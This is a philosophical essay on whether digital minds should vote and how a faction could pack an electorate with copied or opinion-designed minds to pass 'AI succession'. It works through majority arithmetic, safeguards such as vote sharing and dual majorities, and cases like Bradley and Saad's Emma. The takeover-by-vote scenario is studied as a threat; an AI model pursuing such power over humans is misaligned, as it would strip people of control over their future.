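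Vote sharing could also give a faction a reason to copy its opponents. Suppose some of the 60 million opponents are digital minds, and a supporter steals the code of one, makes nine copies and changes their politics. If all ten minds share the original's vote, the victim keeps a tenth of it and the copies cast the rest for succession. Doing this to just over 11.1 million opponents would win a simple majority. To prevent this, the law would have to reduce the vote of whoever made the copies instead of the victim's.

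### Giving illegal copies less power

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power. This approach deals with theft more directly, because an unauthorised copy would not take a share of its victim's vote. How well this approach prevents packing depends on how small the reduced vote is and how quickly people can make copies.

If each illegal copy had a hundredth of a vote, supporters of succession would need just over two billion copies for a simple majority. Making them would take about five and a half years at a million copies a day, long enough for the police to find them, but a little over three minutes at Calo's rate. Enough copies could win a majority with any fixed fraction of a vote each, so the safest choices are to give illegal copies no vote at all or one fixed total that they all share.

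A faction that controlled the legislature could also get around the rule by licensing its own copies and banning everyone else's. And the threat of punishment would deter people poorly in a vote on succession, because if the creators won, they or their allies might control the courts before anyone could put them on trial.

### Limits from the earlier cases

Following Edward VII's condition for creating peers, the 100 million existing voters could decide whether to admit new digital minds before anyone made them. Baum argues that a society cannot use its combined values to decide whose values to combine, because the answer depends on who already counts. Voting before the new minds exist does not remove that circularity, but it excludes no one who already exists and could object. A faction could still create minds for some other purpose and propose succession later, so the law could limit the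 vote on succession to people and minds who had been on the electoral roll for at least ten years.

Like Canada's limit on extra senators, a cap on new digital voters would still let them decide a close vote. Five million new voters could turn a defeat of 48 million to 52 million into a win by one million, though they could not reverse a defeat of 40 million to 60 million. If the cap lasted, it might also leave a billion digital minds with five million votes. That could exclude most of the population from government, whereas the peerage cap of 1719 would have closed one chamber to new families.

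If admitting new voters required consent, few people could judge neutrally whether to give it, since existing voters would lose influence and creators would gain allies. An independent electoral commission might do better, provided that no faction could choose its members the way Fidesz chose those of Hungary's nominating committee. The commission would decide when digital minds became voters, even if companies made them.

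For digital minds, the test of a prior claim works only if officials apply it before the minds are made. The residents of Washington, D.C. had a claim to representation before anyone planned to give them senators, but minds that a faction plans to make have no claim to a vote yet. Once they exist and live under the country's laws, they may have as strong a claim as Washington's residents. Waiting until then to apply the test would reward the faction for acting quickly.

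Requiring separate majorities among humans and among digital minds would suit votes on succession particularly well. If all 100 million original voters were human, they would still reject succession by 60 million to 40 million, even if supporters added ten billion digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should live under one constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples. Requiring two majorities on a few major questions would be a compromise between those arrangements.

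This rule would give humans a veto even if they became a tiny minority, which would be hard to defend for taxes or ordinary laws. A veto over succession is easier to defend, because humans would be giving up power and probably could not vote to take it back.

### Equal moral status and unequal votes

All of these rules would give some minds less voting power than others. Shulman and Bostrom's own principle of ontogeny non-discrimination seems to count against that. Under this principle, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Suppose two digital minds are alike except that one is unique and the other is one of a million copies. Vote sharing gives the unique mind a full vote and the copied mind a millionth of one.

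Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans. If people could duplicate themselves at will, most of us would probably want a law to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most duplicates. A law that applied equally to human and digital duplicates would not be prejudiced against machines. Shulman and Bostrom take the danger of such prejudice seriously, and ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

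The test is harder to justify to the copied mind, which did not choose to be one of a million. Many countries once denied rights to children born outside marriage, partly to discourage their parents, and have since decided that this was unfair to the children. Taking votes from illegal copies to deter their makers is open to the same objection. Vote sharing is somewhat fairer because the creator loses voting power too.

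Copies can have equal moral status without having equal votes, because a vote gives its holder power over other people. A copy's pain should matter as much as anyone else's, and no creator should be able to reduce each copy's protection from harm by making more copies. But if 80 million copies share their creator's views and each has a full vote, the creator in effect has more than 80 million votes while every other voter has one. Those other voters, who also have equal moral status, could reasonably object.

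This argument depends on the copies thinking alike. It justifies a small share for a copy made last week to win an election, but not for one that has lived independently for decades. A fair law would let each copy's share grow towards a full vote, even though this would eventually give a patient faction some of the votes it wanted. Limiting the mass production of copies would reduce the conflict, because fewer minds would have a good claim to a vote that the rest of society had reason to withhold.

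## Whether the views of new digital minds may be designed

Some of Jack Lang's councillors failed to vote for abolishing their chamber, and most of the western states that Republicans had admitted voted against the party in 1896. These politicians could choose their new voters but could not decide what those voters would think, whereas a maker of digital minds might also be able to design their views.

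In the country of 100 million voters where succession is losing by 40 million to 60 million, supporters of succession need just over 20 million new minds if every one votes as intended, and more if some do not. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that identical copies provide a great deal of data for predicting the next copy's behavior. A faction could run a trial election among a few copies before paying for the rest.

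### Engineering consent

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may create minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans. They think such privileges could be a wise compromise even if moral theory would not recommend them, and they compare humans to other groups that societies protect at some expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the case is stronger if the new minds endorse the arrangement themselves.

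That endorsement would be weak evidence that the arrangement is fair, because the people who benefit from the arrangement would have built the endorsement in. Shulman and Bostrom accept that even a good outcome leaves a question about procedure, and they test it by comparing ways of shaping children's attitudes. Parents and schools routinely teach respect for elders and existing institutions. A plan to produce the same attitudes by altering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, even if it were safe and equally available to everyone. A child can argue with a teacher, but here the parents would be fixing the child's inclinations in detail before it had a mind of its own to take part.

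Digital minds may differ from humans in two ways that bear on whether their views may be designed, though neither settles the question. First, parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a programmer may have no such default and has to train the mind towards something. If some choice is unavoidable, it seems reasonable to make one with good consequences. Second, a human engineered to want something may have deeper desires that conflict with it, and so feel guilty or thwarted. Designers might be able to avoid this by giving a digital mind a more unified character, or by adding respect for human interests while leaving the rest of its life alone.

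The lack of a default justifies less than it seems to, because someone who trains a mind to do accounts has to choose its objective but not its opinion on succession. The point about inner conflict is a good answer to the worry that designed minds would suffer. It is less reassuring about their independence, since a mind whose desires all agree has little reason to doubt any of them.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. They say that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests, particularly if someone engineered the consent. They also say that people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. They would prefer new minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population.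 Minds made to overturn a 60% majority would not meet that last condition.

### The objection from autonomy

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that some designed preferences wrong the mind that has them. He imagines AIs that are about as sophisticated as humans and want only to serve people. They enjoy the work and could leave at any time, but never want to. Bales thinks creating them would still impair their autonomy, which he understands roughly as governing oneself. He treats this as a strong moral reason against creating them, though other reasons could outweigh it.

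Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, so the dean hypnotises Beth until her psychology matches Ann's. The two women now have much the same ambitions, but most people would say that only Ann is autonomous. Bales concludes that autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their desires and on how others have treated them. He admits that both claims are controversial. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on how a mind works now could reject much of his argument.

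According to Bales, a willing servant's desires are derivative: it wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and it has no desires unconnected with serving. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. He argues that both show too little respect for their own worth. The servant's makers also show disrespect, because they direct another mind's agency toward their own wishes and treat it as a tool.

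One objection is that breeding labradors to enjoy retrieving seems harmless. Bales replies that labradors have many desires of their own and much simpler agency. Another objection is that the servant is no worse off, since it would not have existed without its desire to serve. Bales answers that a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery act wrongly, even if the child's life is better than no life. The example shows that a maker can wrong someone without making them worse off, but it is harsher than willing servitude because the child would be forced to obey.

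In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose requirements for any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human. Its makers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those they might impose. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. One of their examples, which Bradley and Saad (2025) quote in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that dives into the Sun to gather information. It knows that its makers gave it this wish and is delighted to have it.

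### One fixed opinion

A faction could design minds to vote for AI succession without making them servants. These minds could have jobs, friends and hobbies, and one fixed conviction that AI should inherit the future. Most of their desires would not derive from someone else's, and wanting power for minds like their own does not suggest a lack of self-respect.

In Mele's account, makers compel a mind if they give it desires that it cannot shed. But humans seem to have a few such desires too, such as the desire for food, and Bales thinks we remain autonomous because so many of our other desires are our own. He accepts that, on this account, makers would not impair an AI's autonomy just by ensuring that it served humans to some extent. By the same reasoning, they could build in one political opinion without impairing its autonomy. Bales could still object that the opinion was there to serve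 the makers, but the mind would have far more autonomy than a willing servant.

The 60 million opponents of succession would have a separate complaint that the new minds' votes on this ballot repeat their maker's vote, however freely those minds run the rest of their lives.

Giving the minds the freedom to explore other values that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe would help, because they could then reconsider succession, but a faction might still win. Suppose each mind can change its view but is still 80% likely to vote for succession. Each one then adds an average of 0.6 votes to the margin, so a faction would expect to win with just over 33 million minds instead of 20 million. If minds are cheap to make, it might pay for the extra 13 million.

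### How to recognise a designed opinion

On polling day, a mind made to favour succession might look just like one that a company made for office work and that later came to favour it. Either might be able to change its view, whatever its maker intended. Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two apart.

| Evidence | What would suggest a built-in opinion | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
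| Training records | The maker rewarded support for succession | Makers can falsify records |
| Timing and numbers | A large batch appears just before a close vote | A patient faction would start years earlier |
| Early copies given different experiences | Nearly all of them reach the same opinion | The reasons for that opinion may be good |
| Responses to argument | None of the minds ever changes its view | A maker could train a few to switch |
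| An earlier saved version of the mind | It rejects the change in its own views | It may already have had the opinion |

The last test adapts a safeguard from Bostrom and Shulman, who suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. The test would work best for minds, including stolen ones, whose politics someone altered after they were made.

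The best test of whether a mind can revise its view would probably be to rerun early copies of it. If officials gave 1,000 copies different friends, reading and work, and 990 still favoured succession, they would have good reason to suspect that the opinion was built in. If only 550 did, experience evidently made a difference. Neither result would show what the maker intended. A company might have instilled the opinion by accident, through training meant for something else, so officials would also need its records.

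These tests could also mistreat the copies. Bradley and Saad describe an imaginary company that tests Emma, a digital emulation of a human brain, by confining her, deceiving her about where she is and deleting many of her copies. They argue that doing this to a mind with human-like interests would seriously wrong it. If officials raised a thousand copies in different circumstances, each copy would have its own life, and officials could not simply switch them all off once they had their answer.

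### Giving up power without packing

Humans might also hand over power without anyone planning to pack the electorate. Some people may want digital companions that value their own freedom, because a friend who did not mind being owned would seem fake. Others may copy their own minds into computers or want digital children. People who came to see these minds as equals might free them, pay them and eventually let them vote. Courts might extend some rights before legislatures had considered where that could lead. The process could be slow, since Caviola and Saad's respondents expected little early support for civil rights for digital minds.

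Once such minds were a majority, they could vote for succession even if their values were much like ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might one day keep ten digital minds alive for a year. A voter who wanted scarce resources to do the most good could conclude that less should go to humans. Many people already reason this way about scarce medicines, though few would apply the same reasoning to the survival of their own group.

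That vote would not be packed, because nobody chose the new voters for their views on succession. Humans could still lose control of their future, and many who had supported votes for digital minds might never have meant to decide that question. Other cases could be less clear. A company whose owners favoured succession might sell freedom-loving companions partly because it expected them to vote for it, and its commercial motive would make the political one hard to prove.

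### A majority designed to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could share resources in a way that suits both. Advanced AI could create so much wealth that if digital minds received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, each side might do nearly as well by its own standards as if it had everything. This arrangement could be hard to maintain once digital minds outnumber humans and think faster. As one approach, they suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live very good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design later generations.

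Creating guardians is also a way of packing the vote, but for the other side. If 300 million digital minds already opposed the arrangement, its makers would need 600 million guardians to hold two-thirds of the digital vote.

Defenders of the plan could say that it protects a minority, while packing for succession would take everything from a minority. The stakes do differ, but supporters of succession could answer that they are freeing a digital majority from rules made by a small human minority. Defenders could also say that people can reconsider human control later, whereas succession is probably final. But if every generation of guardians builds the same loyalty into the next, human control could become just as permanent. Bostrom and Shulman warn against early choices that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They also note that exact copies of committed minds could enforce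 tyranny as well as minority rights.

The guardians' makers would have to choose between relying on them and giving them the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend, because some guardians with that freedom would probably change their minds. If 1% of the remaining guardians did so each year and nobody moved the other way, the guardians would lose their majority among the 900 million digital minds after 29 years.

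Ordinary safety training could have a similar effect without any plan to influence an election. When Bradley and Saad's Emma starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad call this deliberate manipulation of her beliefs and goals brainwashing. If minds like Emma later received the vote, years of safety training would have filled the electorate with opponents of succession. A law that admitted these minds but excluded minds trained to favour succession would also rig the vote.

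It would be fairer to design digital minds to respect lawful procedure and other people's basic rights, without giving them an opinion on succession. Officials who swear to uphold a constitution make a similar commitment. This design would not be perfectly neutral, because law-abiding minds would respect a human veto if the constitution included one. They could still argue for repealing the veto, and vote to do so if the law allowed. A disposition like this may be necessary, since a human veto would have little effect if the digital majority did not honour it.

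### Counting interests without counting votes

If officials proved that a faction had made 20 million minds to vote for secession, they might reasonably refuse to count those votes, but the minds could still feel pain, make friends and want to go on living. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that creating human-like AIs would not reduce our duties to them, and that we would probably owe them more than we owe strangers. If the makers also wronged these minds by fixing their opinions, that is a further reason to treat them well.

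Governments already have to consider the health and safety of young children, who cannot vote. The law could likewise protect designed minds from cruelty, deletion and unpaid work without letting them decide the future of humanity.

But counting interests could still allow packing. Suppose a government decided on succession by adding up everyone's welfare, and counted a satisfied preference as part of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. A faction could similarly make millions of minds that wanted succession, and their satisfaction would count in favour of succession. A government could avoid this by considering how each outcome would affect the minds' lives and ignoring the mere fact that they wanted one outcome.

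A ruthless faction might design minds that would suffer terribly if succession failed. Their pain would be real, and ignoring it because someone had planned it would be cruel. The government could offer to relieve the distress, with the minds' consent, which would be a much smaller concession than handing over the future. If the minds refused, the government would have to weigh their suffering against everyone else's interests, knowing that giving in would encourage others to do the same.

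### Wrongful disenfranchisement

Good treatment does not fully satisfy a mind that wants a say in decisions. Bradley and Saad list wrongful disenfranchisement as one of ten ways the company mistreats Emma. She cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and the company prevents her from developing political views so that she will not annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad argue that rational agents like Emma have a strong interest in taking part in decisions that affect them. They think having a welfare officer represent her inside the company would be far from enough, because she also lives under laws and institutions that the company does not control.

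A designed voter could argue that humans do not choose the sources of their opinions either. Someone raised in a strict political or religious community can still vote, even if their vote is predictable. The best reply is that a maker could shape the views of 20 million minds, far more than any parent could, and that many children reject what their parents taught them. This difference gives other voters a reason to limit the maker's influence, but the individual mind has done nothing to deserve exclusion.

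Testing voters for designed opinions would also be open to abuse. Southern US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and officials could similarly call any opinion they disliked "designed". To reduce that danger, legislators could set the standard of proof before a vote was called, base the test on how makers trained a mind instead of what it believed, and allow appeals. They would have to apply the same standard to minds trained to protect humans.

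The exclusion could also be narrow, barring designed minds only from ballots on which a maker had fixed their view. They could still vote on taxes and other ordinary laws, with copies sharing a vote where that rule applied. They could also campaign on the questions they were barred from voting on, and could gain a vote on them after having time to hear other arguments and a real chance to change their minds.

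The rule would wrong some of the excluded minds, because they would have favoured succession anyway. That wrong is easier to accept if the exclusion is temporary, since a country can vote again on succession but probably could not undo it. This reasoning would not justify excluding them permanently. If officials kept finding reasons to make a billion digital minds wait, humans would be deciding those minds' future without them, which is what opponents of succession fear would happen to humans.
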